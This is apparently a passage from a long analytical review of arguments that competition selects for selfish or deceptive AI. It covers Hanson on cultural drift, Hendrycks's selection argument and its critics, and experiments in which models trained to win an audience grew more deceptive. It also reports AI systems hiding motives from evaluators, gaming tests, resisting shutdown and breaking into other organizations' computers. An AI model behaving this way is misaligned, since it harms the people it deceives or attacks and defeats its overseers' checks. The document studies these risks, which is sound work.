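### Why our era can afford mistakes

Bostrom attributed the small families and ample leisure of rich countries to an evolutionary disequilibrium. Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009) similarly explains them as features of a brief and unusual period. Incomes can't keep rising for long on a cosmic scale. If income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Fast-growing groups such as the Hutterites would eventually bring income per person back to near subsistence, unless strong central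 controls prevented it. Hanson still expects people in that world to be "basically happy".

Before then, wealth protects people from their mistakes. A subsistence farmer who acted on a wild theory about seed might starve, while a rich person can hold equally wild theories and survive. Hanson adds that people evolved to spend more on leisure, charity, medicine and morals in good times, when it is useful to build a reputation for bad times. Compared with our ancestors' world, our whole era counts as good times. Habits of self-deception that once helped people impress their allies no longer fit a world that changes so fast, and professional storytellers and advertisers exploit them more skilfully than anyone in an ancestral tribe could.

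Hanson thinks our descendants will have more in common with ancient foragers than with us. He expects them to live, as foragers did, in scattered societies with slow growth, low incomes and mostly adaptive behaviour. They might remember our era as the time when deluded people made choices, for example about nuclear weapons or robots, that permanently changed everyone's options.

The essay conflates false beliefs with values that don't spread, calling both delusions. Someone who thinks a useless medicine works has made an error, but someone who has one child because she prefers to spend her time painting has not, even if her preference becomes rarer. A reader of the essay also doubted that everyone would be free to reproduce, since whoever is in charge may restrict reproduction where it causes trouble. Hanson already allows for this by making an exception for central controls, but his prediction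 of subsistence then applies only to a world without them.

### Cultures that no longer die

Fifteen years later, Hanson decided that he had stopped thinking too soon. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), he says he had seen variety and selection among cultures shrink, but had not noticed that cultures were also changing faster from within, or thought much about how painful it might be to return to adaptive behaviour. He now calls the problem cultural drift. On The Jim Rutt Show, he introduced it by saying that people expect new houses and gadgets, but find in old age that the culture has changed too, apparently even in its deepest values.

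In *Our Big Oops* he compares culture to a car. A driver stays on the road if her speed, the bends and her slow reactions don't together exceed what she can correct. Likewise, culture stays adaptive if there is enough variety and selection to correct for changes in the environment and in the culture itself. He thinks that all of these conditions have become worse:

| | Three centuries ago | Today |
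|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | National cultures merging into one dominant elite culture |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and pandemics | Cultures hardly ever die; differences in fertility are the main pressure left |
| Environment | Population doubles in about a thousand years | World economy doubles in less than twenty |
| Change from within | Peasants are reluctant to change their customs | People admire activists who push for big changes |

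Hanson's concern is limited to norms that are hard to vary alone, because everyone nearby enforces them or because they work only if others follow them too. A couple who wanted to marry at nineteen and have six children, for example, would find that schools, employers and friends all expected something else. A firm, by contrast, can try new software on its own, and competition among firms still works very well. Hanson compares norms that are hard to vary alone to the features that define a species. Biological evolution improves those features faster when there are many small species, and he thinks the same is true of cultures.

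Hanson's term "cultural drift" covers change with several causes. Some of the drift is random. Some is a predictable return to human nature as the pressures that once turned foragers into farmers relax, which would give people more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, work, religion and fertility. Activists also cause much of the drift, and some of this may be reflection. If an activist uses good arguments to convince people that slavery is wrong, their values change for reasons they can endorse, but the change still counts as cultural drift if it had little to do with adaptive pressure.

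Falling fertility is Hanson's main evidence, though he also mentions rising mental illness, legal complexity and excessive spending on education and medicine. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups that resist the wider culture, such as the Amish and the Haredim, would then take over, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. Hanson says these groups double every twenty years. At that rate, a hypothetical group of 300,000 would grow to nearly ten billion in three centuries.

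In 2021 Hanson expected strong selection, and now he complains that selection is weak. The two views are compatible if the weakness is temporary. Selection will eventually replace a culture that has too few children, and Hanson fears what people would lose in the meantime. In *Our Big Oops* he tells people who don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive that lineages that behave maladaptively disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through her descendants needs them to survive.

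### Letting AI cultures compete

Hanson thinks most solutions would be nearly as bad as the problem. More poverty, war and disease would strengthen selection but would also cause suffering. Splitting the world into many closed societies would restore variety, but it would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Ordinary subcultures wouldn't be enough, because their children would rejoin the dominant culture.

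AI systems or ems might help with cultural drift because they would earn subsistence wages and face strong competition. *Our Big Oops* adds the condition that they be free to evolve cultures independent of human ones. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026), Hanson became a little more optimistic. People dislike letting capitalism run more of human life, but they seem readier to let it run the world of AIs, where it might select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. He thinks people could prevent this if they love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, as they protect humans, or hate them so much that they force them to follow human culture.

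Someone who wants AI systems to keep human values would see that last safeguard as the whole point. One reader asked why anyone should want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson thinks adaptive descendants need not be human, so he sees this as a smaller loss than his critic does.

By July 2026, in *The End of Culture*, Hanson favoured steering culture deliberately. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps by studying firms first, and then build governments that can achieve the goals they are given. One candidate is his own proposal, futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. The hardest step would be getting people to value adaptation itself. Since few want to, he suggests goals that a collapse of civilization would delay, such as getting a million people living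 in space sooner. He still thinks that drift might end soon after AIs replace humans in the economy. Bostrom also wants to steer evolution, but to protect good things that might be unfit, whereas Hanson would steer values towards fitness so that civilization lasts.

### What low fertility shows

Critics have questioned whether low fertility is evidence of weak selection. One reader of Overcoming Bias argued that it shows strong selection on ideas. Ideas now spread mostly between unrelated people, so an idea can do very well while its holders have few children, much as a parasite can thrive in an infertile host. Another reader recalled that the cultural evolution scholars Boyd and Richerson trace falling birth rates to competition for status, which is more like the growth of a peacock's tail than like drift. On either account, people would still have too few children to replace themselves,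 so much of Hanson's forecast could still hold. But his remedy would need to change, because more competition might make the trouble worse if it comes from strong selection for the wrong things. One commenter observes that highly capitalist countries already have low birth rates. Hanson answers that drift came from capitalism changing its own areas too fast for the rest of life to keep up, and that letting it run everything would solve this.

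The claim that a smaller population would innovate less is also open to doubt. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who interviewed Hanson and largely accepts his diagnosis, traces the claim to models by economists such as Charles Jones, who said that his results were not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson think that universities and other specialized institutions have made progress less sensitive to population size. Hanson replied that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, but the interviewer still doubts that anyone can predict something as patchy as the history of invention from population alone. Hanson concedes that cheap human-level AI could also keep the economy growing, and the interviewer found him too pessimistic about getting it within fifty to a hundred years.

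### Whether being adaptive is a merit

In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, Hanson applied his warning to the question of which minds deserve to inherit the future. His claim that a successor must be adaptive is plausible as a minimum requirement, since even an admirable successor could achieve little if it soon died out. But the claim gives no reason to prefer the most adaptive of several successors that would all survive.

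The word "adaptive" is also ambiguous. One commenter on Overcoming Bias points out that it can describe a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have many children, or an AI system that earns money for its owner. Something can be adaptive in one sense but not in another. Nuclear weapons, for example, are adaptive for a nation that wants to deter invasion, but they make a war that kills everyone more likely. Another commenter compares selection to a river, which shapes a canyon without aiming for a particular shape. AI cultures would also change the markets that selected them, so there might be no fixed standard of adaptation to aim for.

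*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a 2024 talk by Hanson, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection among cultures has worked. Hanson tells his audience to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he lists, such as liberality and innovation, matter to people who already value them. Hanson agreed and said that the outside view helps people see the threat to things they value about their culture and would lose if another replaced it. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports that Hanson especially fears losing truth-seeking, his own "sacred" value, but it suggests that something like monasteries might preserve it with less sacrifice.

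This reply makes adaptiveness a means of preserving other values. Someone who loves free inquiry has reason to want a culture that both practises it and raises enough children, and might give up some lesser value to get one. But the argument doesn't establish which values deserve saving, and it gives her no reason to welcome more adaptive values in general. A commenter on Hanson's blog illustrated this point with the example of loyalty. Competition between groups might favour people who care more about their own group than about outsiders. Anyone who believes that everyone's welfare matters equally would then have a reason to stop cultural competition, unless the rot that Hanson predicts would destroy that belief too.

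## Hendrycks's argument that competition among developers selects selfish AI systems

Hanson hopes that markets will select AI cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects similar selection but thinks it could cause humanity to lose control of its future. He argues that companies and armed forces will adopt the AI systems that best help them beat their rivals, and that those systems will tend to deceive people, seek power and observe few moral limits. This could happen even if most developers would prefer safer systems.

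Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition weakens people's attempts to choose safe designs. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, except under special conditions that he doesn't expect to hold between AI systems and humans. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks illustrates this with a story about the limits that users set on their AI agents. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things, so the rival grows and other companies copy its agent. After months or years without a mishap, people stop checking the agents' work, and eventually they give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.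 Breaking the law helps the rival only where it earns more than it costs in fines and lost customers, so the story assumes fairly weak enforcement.

### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. This information is genes in an animal, and might be code or learned habits in an AI system. The agent doesn't have to intend the effect. A male lion that kills another male's cubs isn't malicious, but the killing makes their mother ready to mate again sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread. Similarly, an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. An AI system that sacrificed itself for others like it would also count as selfish, because it would be helping its own information spread, as a bee does when it dies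 defending its hive.

This definition makes the conclusion easier to establish but less alarming. A harmless bookkeeping program that spreads by replacing bookkeepers is selfish in this sense. Hendrycks also writes that selfish AI systems "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", but this claim about motives doesn't follow from how a program spreads. The danger comes from a narrower set of traits, such as deceiving the people in charge or being hard to switch off, so Hendrycks has to show that selection favours those traits.

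### Applying the conditions for selection to AI

Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions, which the first section applied to values. He expects variation among AI agents because users want different things from them. He expects retention because developers customize old models, reuse their designs and data, and train new systems to imitate earlier ones. Successors need only resemble their predecessors. The third condition, differential fitness, holds if people copy or keep some systems more than others.

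People often copy an AI system because it is useful, but other traits also help systems spread. An assistant might only seem useful, for example because it tells users what they want to hear. Or a company might depend on it so heavily in daily operations that nobody dares to turn it off, while a competitor that is easy to turn off disappears.

To show that this logic isn't limited to biology, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations. He describes it only in words. A standard form is

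Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, such as how often an AI agent cheats, and w is its fitness, the number of successors it leaves. A bar marks a population average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors, and E means the average over the population.

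Suppose half of all agents always cheat (z = 1) and half never do (z = 0). An honest agent leaves one successor on average, and a cheat leaves 1.2 because it wins more business. Average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05, so the first term is about 0.045, and the share of cheats rises from 50% to 54.5%. If developers find one in ten of the cheats' successors and retrain them to be honest, the second term becomes about −0.055, and the share of cheats falls from 50% to 49.1%.

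Lewontin's conditions therefore don't determine which traits selection will favour, or whether it will outweigh what developers do on purpose. If buyers avoided cheats, the first term would be negative too. Hendrycks says that once the conditions hold, the only remaining question is how intense the pressure will be. He expects intense pressure if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and face strong competition. But whether the pressure favours dangerous traits is also an open question. The economist Tyler Cowen asked for an actual model, of the kind common in biology and economics, before anyone drew such extreme conclusions (*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Marginal Revolution, 2023).

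Hendrycks also cites the history of chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays much better and can learn other games, but its decisions are harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they would keep a system they knew was deceiving them.

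### Why human altruism might not carry over

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry members of their group, and people who help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such altruism and doubts that the same mechanisms would make AI systems kind to humans.

Reciprocity makes it worthwhile to help those who may return the favour, or to build a reputation for helpfulness. But AI systems far more capable than any human would gain little from our favours, much as people gain little from cooperating with ravens. Kin selection lets a gene for helping relatives spread, because relatives often carry the same gene. The usual condition is r × b > c, where r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion.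 An AI system and a human share almost no relevant information, so r is close to zero, and kin selection would instead favour AI systems that help each other. Group selection, in which groups of cooperators beat other groups, would protect people only if groups that included humans did better than groups of AI systems alone.

Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could work for as long as people have something to offer. That period might be long, since people currently pay for the computers and decide which models run on them.

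Hendrycks says that relying on reflection to make AI systems kinder requires assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that these truths are good for humans if AI systems apply them, and that AI systems will act on them. Any of these might be true, but he thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three. An AI system that became a utilitarian might replace humans with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to lie to people or kill them, but not care whether their lives went well.

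Competition could also undo the results of reflection. If AI systems can edit their own values, Hendrycks expects those that care about fitness above all else to outcompete the rest, a process he calls fitness convergence. Hanson similarly predicts that our descendants will consciously want descendants. Hanson decided that the drawbacks of stopping evolution outweighed the benefits, but Hendrycks sees fitness convergence as another reason to stop it.

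### His proposed remedies

Hendrycks thinks every safeguard has flaws, so he wants several layers of them. The first is to reward AI systems for the right things in training, which is hard. He gives the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. To avoid giving an AI system a single flawed goal, he suggests a "moral parliament". The system simulates delegates for several moral theories, with more delegates for the theories that seem more likely to be true, and follows the agreement they reach.

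A second layer is inside the system. A separate module called an artificial conscience would block immoral actions even when nobody was watching, and other tools would search the network for signs of deception. A third layer is an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and humans that would oppose any system that tried to seize too much power. Like Bostrom's singleton, it would change which agents do well, but it would leave power divided among its members. Hendrycks admits that the coalition would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and that the result would be catastrophic if its members colluded against humans.

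Hendrycks ends by recommending that people support safety research. He also recommends that they avoid giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, and avoid building systems that can suffer, because rights would limit people's control over which systems spread. Finally, he recommends that companies and nations cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. This last recommendation seems the most important if his argument is right, because a developer could gain an advantage by leaving out any safeguard that made its systems less competitive.

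### Breeding for docility

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI is the likely result. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary in temperament, pass it on, and leave different numbers of puppies. But people have controlled which dogs breed, often choosing meek and obedient ones and killing those that attacked humans. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a goal in mind.

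They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet this definition so far, because companies decide which models to develop, release and retire. GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because their traits depend on what the breeders want. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

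Hendrycks had discussed this distinction in an appendix, where he says that people who choose AI designs often choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want. On this view, a breeder who must sell the fastest dogs or go bankrupt has little freedom to breed gentle ones, even if she prefers them.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had predicted competition would erode its standards.

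### When buyers can't see the methods

Passengers can avoid a dangerous airline without understanding jet engines, because crashes are very hard to hide. Domestication gives less protection when buyers can see what an AI system achieves but not how. Suppose a company tries two sales agents and keeps the one that brings in more revenue. If lying to customers raises revenue, and complaints come late or never, the company will tend to keep an agent that lies, even though it selected with a clear goal in mind. It may not mind, since most of the harm falls on its customers.

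Boudry and Friederich consider a related objection, that developers don't understand how their systems work inside. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing any genetics. That is a good answer when the behaviour is visible, as it is when a dog bites, but some products behave well only when someone is checking. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during tests, so the US government rewarded cars for passing the test while believing it was rewarding clean cars.

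An AI system that understands how people are selecting it might likewise hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular, because a system must already be selfish to have selfish motives to hide. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would need selfishness to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

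Deception could spread even if no system starts with a selfish motive. Some systems will mislead their evaluators by accident. Evaluators will penalize the errors they catch, but they will reward any they miss, and later models will resemble those that scored well. Developers could therefore remove all the deception they notice and still be left with other kinds. How much remains depends on how good their checks are.

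Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they competed for computing power and money over many generations. Human error might release systems into this state, or a rogue group might set up such a competition on purpose.

They doubt that greater intelligence would make blind selection more important, since a superintelligent system would plan its own development. This is plausible for a system without rivals. But if there were several, each might have to plan for growth or fall behind, like Hanson's colonists.

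### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when language models learn from an audience that can't check their claims. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A third model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages at a time.

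El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that the majority had preferred and discarded the others. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the messages. Finally, GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for harmful content. These are the shares it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

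| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

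The rate rose in nine of the ten cases. One trained model's output described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The abstract gives relative changes, which sound more dramatic. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these Llama results came from two different training methods.

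It is unclear how much the falsehoods helped the models win. The simpler kind of training raised the share of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented products from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it raised Qwen's win rate against the untrained model by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of rewarding the winners from the effect of the extra training itself. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its greater appeal wasn't limited to the simulated audience, but this doesn't show that false claims won them over.

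The experiment selected among messages rather than AI systems, since no dishonest model replaced an honest one. It shows that a training incentive can make models somewhat less truthful, and El and Zou report that this happens even when the models are instructed to be truthful. Whether training also gave the models a stronger general goal of winning remains unknown from this experiment.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) offers some evidence on that question. It tested six language-model agents across 50 scenarios, letting them revise their own strategies as they competed. When only success counted, the agents drifted towards deception, even where honesty could also have worked. The paper attributes this to deceptive strategies carrying over better from one task to another. A habit that carries over between tasks is closer to a value than a false claim in one sales pitch is. But here too, the change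 came from agents learning from incentives, not from some agents replacing others.

### Selection in populations of agents

Other experiments do let some agents or strategies replace others, and their results are more mixed. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play the donor game for ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, decreased among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents.

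*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that this design can't rule out the possibility that the models tended to change their strategies in one direction whichever agents survived. Its market experiment therefore adds a neutral condition without selection, which measures only the second term of the Price equation. The agents also aren't told the rules of their market, so they can't adjust their behaviour to suit the selection.

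*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested complete strategies that models wrote for a repeated game in which players could cooperate or defect. The strategies competed in a Moran process, a standard evolutionary model in which a copy of one individual replaces another, and more successful individuals are more likely to be copied. Newer models from three companies showed a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Because the models had written the strategies, this suggests that competition need not destroy an existing cooperative tendency, but it's little evidence that competition would create one.

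Which agents do well also depends on their environment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes agents that share a stock of fish. In a simulation with simple rule-based agents, altruistic populations sustained the stock longer when fish grew back slowly, while selfish ones overfished and collapsed. When fish were plentiful, small language models that started out selfish often survived longer, because altruistic ones sometimes caught too little and starved.

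The form of competition also affects how agents behave. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of agents' actions when they had to compete to survive. Attacks stopped when every agent survived and they competed only for mates. The paper attributes all of this behaviour to what the models had learned before the experiment, so the results show how agents respond to a situation, not how their values evolve.

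*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) has the design closest to Hendrycks's story. Simulated users choose an AI model and a selfish or collective attitude for their assistant, and tend to copy users whose assistants perform better. Occasionally a model or attitude changes at random. The population kept fluctuating around a typical mix and never settled permanently on one type. Selection in a real market might also change how common selfish assistants are without making them universal.

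### What developers did in 2026

Hendrycks's argument also predicts that competition will make developers give up safety measures they value. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a useful test because it has presented itself as unusually careful. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had already loosened a smaller commitment by May 2025, when it released a model without first describing the next level of risk in the detail it had once promised. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause.

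Anthropic's reasoning was close to Hendrycks's. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made a similar point to TIME. Like the factory owners in the first section who adopted child labour, Anthropic changed its conduct because it expected to fall behind competitors otherwise, and its values may not have changed.

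Competition may not have been the only reason Anthropic dropped its pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that the US defence secretary had given the company a deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use, and that Anthropic also said no single company could contain the highest levels of risk.

Rivals can copy a developer's safety practices as well as its shortcuts, and Anthropic's earlier policy had some influence of this kind before the company weakened it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accuses the company of breaking promises that people had relied on, but credits the earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks. Two American state laws, SB 53 and RAISE, later made such frameworks a legal requirement.

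Events later in the year fit Hendrycks's prediction less well. OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delays costly but said that no particular safety risk had prompted the training delay.

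These decisions count against the strongest version of Hendrycks's claim, on which competition leaves developers no room to hold back, but they are compatible with a weaker version. Anthropic delayed training by only weeks, and Amodei still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also called for rules that would bind other developers, which makes sense if restraint is hard to keep up alone.

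Competition will select against restraint if customers, investors and staff move to developers that paused less. Careful developers will then lose influence even if they never change their minds. A few months is too little time to tell whether this will happen. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion soon after its stock market debut on November 19, so its reputation for caution had not driven it out of the market, though investors had many other reasons to value it.

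The pauses also came after AI systems from several companies had broken into other organizations' computers. Outsiders can sometimes detect such break-ins. Hugging Face, an AI company, noticed an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its system was responsible. But Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and Google didn't disclose this until September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it.

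## Whether good values can survive competition

Bostrom, Hanson and Hendrycks all assume that good values put their holders at a competitive disadvantage. A colony that spends a tenth of its resources on concerts launches fewer seeds, and a company whose agents obey the law gives up some profit. But competition does not select against values that affect only what their holders do after they have won. A colony that loves music, for example, could launch as many seeds as its rivals and hold its concerts a million years later, when it no longer has competitors.

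### Compete now, spend later

Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument in a blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two neighbouring civilizations that begin to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into large numbers of people with happy, interesting lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman concludes that the Locusts have a small advantage.

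Shulman argues partly from physics. Distant galaxies are receding from us, the farthest ones fastest, so colonists can only ever reach those within a few billion light years. This limits the opportunity for selection to act on the colonists. Like Bostrom, Shulman also points out that digital minds could prevent nearly all copying errors.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He rejected the worry that further natural selection would strip away empathy and leave only self-interest and skilful manipulation, because selection favours whoever gains influence in the long run, whatever they want it for. A patient altruist who cares about people a million years from now has as much reason to save and expand as someone who wants to found a dynasty, and more than someone who wants a yacht. He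 also thought that how good a world is depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good, even if that effort is a small part of all activity. If so, altruists might not need to own most of the future to improve it a great deal.

The answer affects what people should work on now. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024), a critique of Christiano's argument, points out that preventing extinction becomes relatively more important if the future will be good, and preventing suffering on an astronomical scale does if it won't be.

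Christiano later named the general claim in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about certain symmetrical board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

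The assumption about the future is looser. Whatever a rival does to gain influence, agents with good values and similar resources can do as well, so their values put them at no inherent disadvantage. People who start with 99% of the world's resources should then still have roughly 99% much later, when they can decide at leisure how to use them. The board-game proof can't establish this, because it depends on both players having the same moves and the same idea of winning. Applied to the future, the argument needs several conditions:

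- Agents with good values care enough about the distant future to wait.
- They are able to carry out the winning strategy, and willing to.
- The strategy doesn't destroy what they meant to use later.
- They and their successors still have the same values when the waiting ends.
- The waiting does end, because at some point they can spend without losing ground to those who don't.

In comments on the post, Wei Dai questioned the first two conditions. He suggested that people may care less about the long term than they would if they thought about it properly, while AI systems with alien goals might care about it more. Christiano expected this to give such systems at most a one-time gain, but Wei Dai answered that even a one-time gain might mean losing much of the universe's potential value. He also expected people to make mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, and thought an AI system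 that deferred to its owner would repeat them.

Christiano replied that he meant a different kind of deference, in which the owner asks for something like money and continued control over it, and the system works out how to get it. That helps owners who make sensible requests, but Christiano himself worried that others would hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed a good idea at the time.

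### Labour, values and what people value

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the strategy-stealing assumption in a talk called "Can goodness compete?" He uses "goodness" to mean familiar things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He needs to assume little about goodness except that it isn't the same as power.

Carlsmith thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI systems can do nearly everything better. But human values could still compete if AI systems earned and fought on people's behalf and brought back resources for people to enjoy. Similarly, when parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, and the parents direct it out of love for the children.

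Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that goals and abilities separate so neatly in real minds. He uses it to set aside two other problems, the weakness of human workers and the technical difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue good goals. Researchers call the extra burden of overcoming that difficulty an alignment tax. Even without an alignment tax, good values might still be a handicap because of their content.

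### Races that one side enjoys

Competition can make everyone worse off without favouring anyone's values. In an arms race, two countries each buy weapons because the other does, though both would rather build schools. Hanson's colonists might all prefer to travel more slowly and waste less. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that future civilizations will stop such races, because every side would gain from stopping and they will have better ways to bargain and make binding commitments. He admits that this would be difficult.

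A race is harder to end if one side wants it to continue. Carlsmith, like Shulman, uses "locusts" for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as they can. He contrasts them with the paperclip maximizer, a standard example of an AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Like the Eudaimonians, it doesn't want to burn a galaxy for fuel, because it needs the matter to make paperclips, so the two could agree not to.

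Now suppose that burning a galaxy would get a ship to the next one 1% faster. Locusts would burn it, and they would gain nothing from an agreement to stop. The Eudaimonians could do the same and end up with burnt galaxies, or refuse and arrive late. In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the podcast ForeCast, Carlsmith adds that this also weakens the Eudaimonians' bargaining position, because they would lose much more from a race than the locusts would.

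### What a 1% advantage is worth

How much the Eudaimonians would lose depends on where the two sides start. The following calculation is an invented illustration, with no source behind its figures, and it treats space as static. Each side spreads in every direction at a steady speed v, so after time t it has filled a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)π(vt)³.

If one side expands 1% faster than the other, and the two spread into separate regions and never meet, the faster side fills about 3% more space (1.01³ ≈ 1.03). But if both start from the same place and head for the same stars, the faster side reaches every star first. At about half the speed of light, it reaches a star a billion light years away roughly 20 million years before its rival.

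Suppose instead that they start a distance D apart and each keeps whatever it reaches first. The border begins almost exactly halfway between them, but it curves around the slower side and closes about 100D behind it.

| Starting positions | What the slower side gets |
|---|---|
| Separate regions that never meet | 97% as much volume as the faster side |
| Distance D apart, with everything within 5D of the midpoint in reach | About 48% of the total |
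| Distance D apart, with no limit on reach | A sphere with a radius of about 50D, and a share that shrinks towards zero |
| The same place | Nothing beyond the starting point |

The slower side therefore does well if it starts far from its rival and both run out of reachable galaxies fairly soon. This is why Shulman's point about receding galaxies matters, but it offers little reassurance if locusts emerge within our own civilization and leave from the same solar system. The speed of light also limits the faster side's advantage, since nothing can travel 1% faster than a ship already moving at 99.5% of light speed.

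### Why attack and defence matter

Arriving first is enough only if the first arrivals can hold their territory. In another invented example, a colony has 100 units of resources and its neighbour is ready to use 100 to invade. If one unit of defence stops 50 units of attack, the colony needs two units for defence and has 98 left for other things, such as concerts. If defence has to match attack unit for unit, the colony must put everything into weapons. A disarmament treaty wouldn't help, because Carlsmith's locusts would be willing to keep building weapons.

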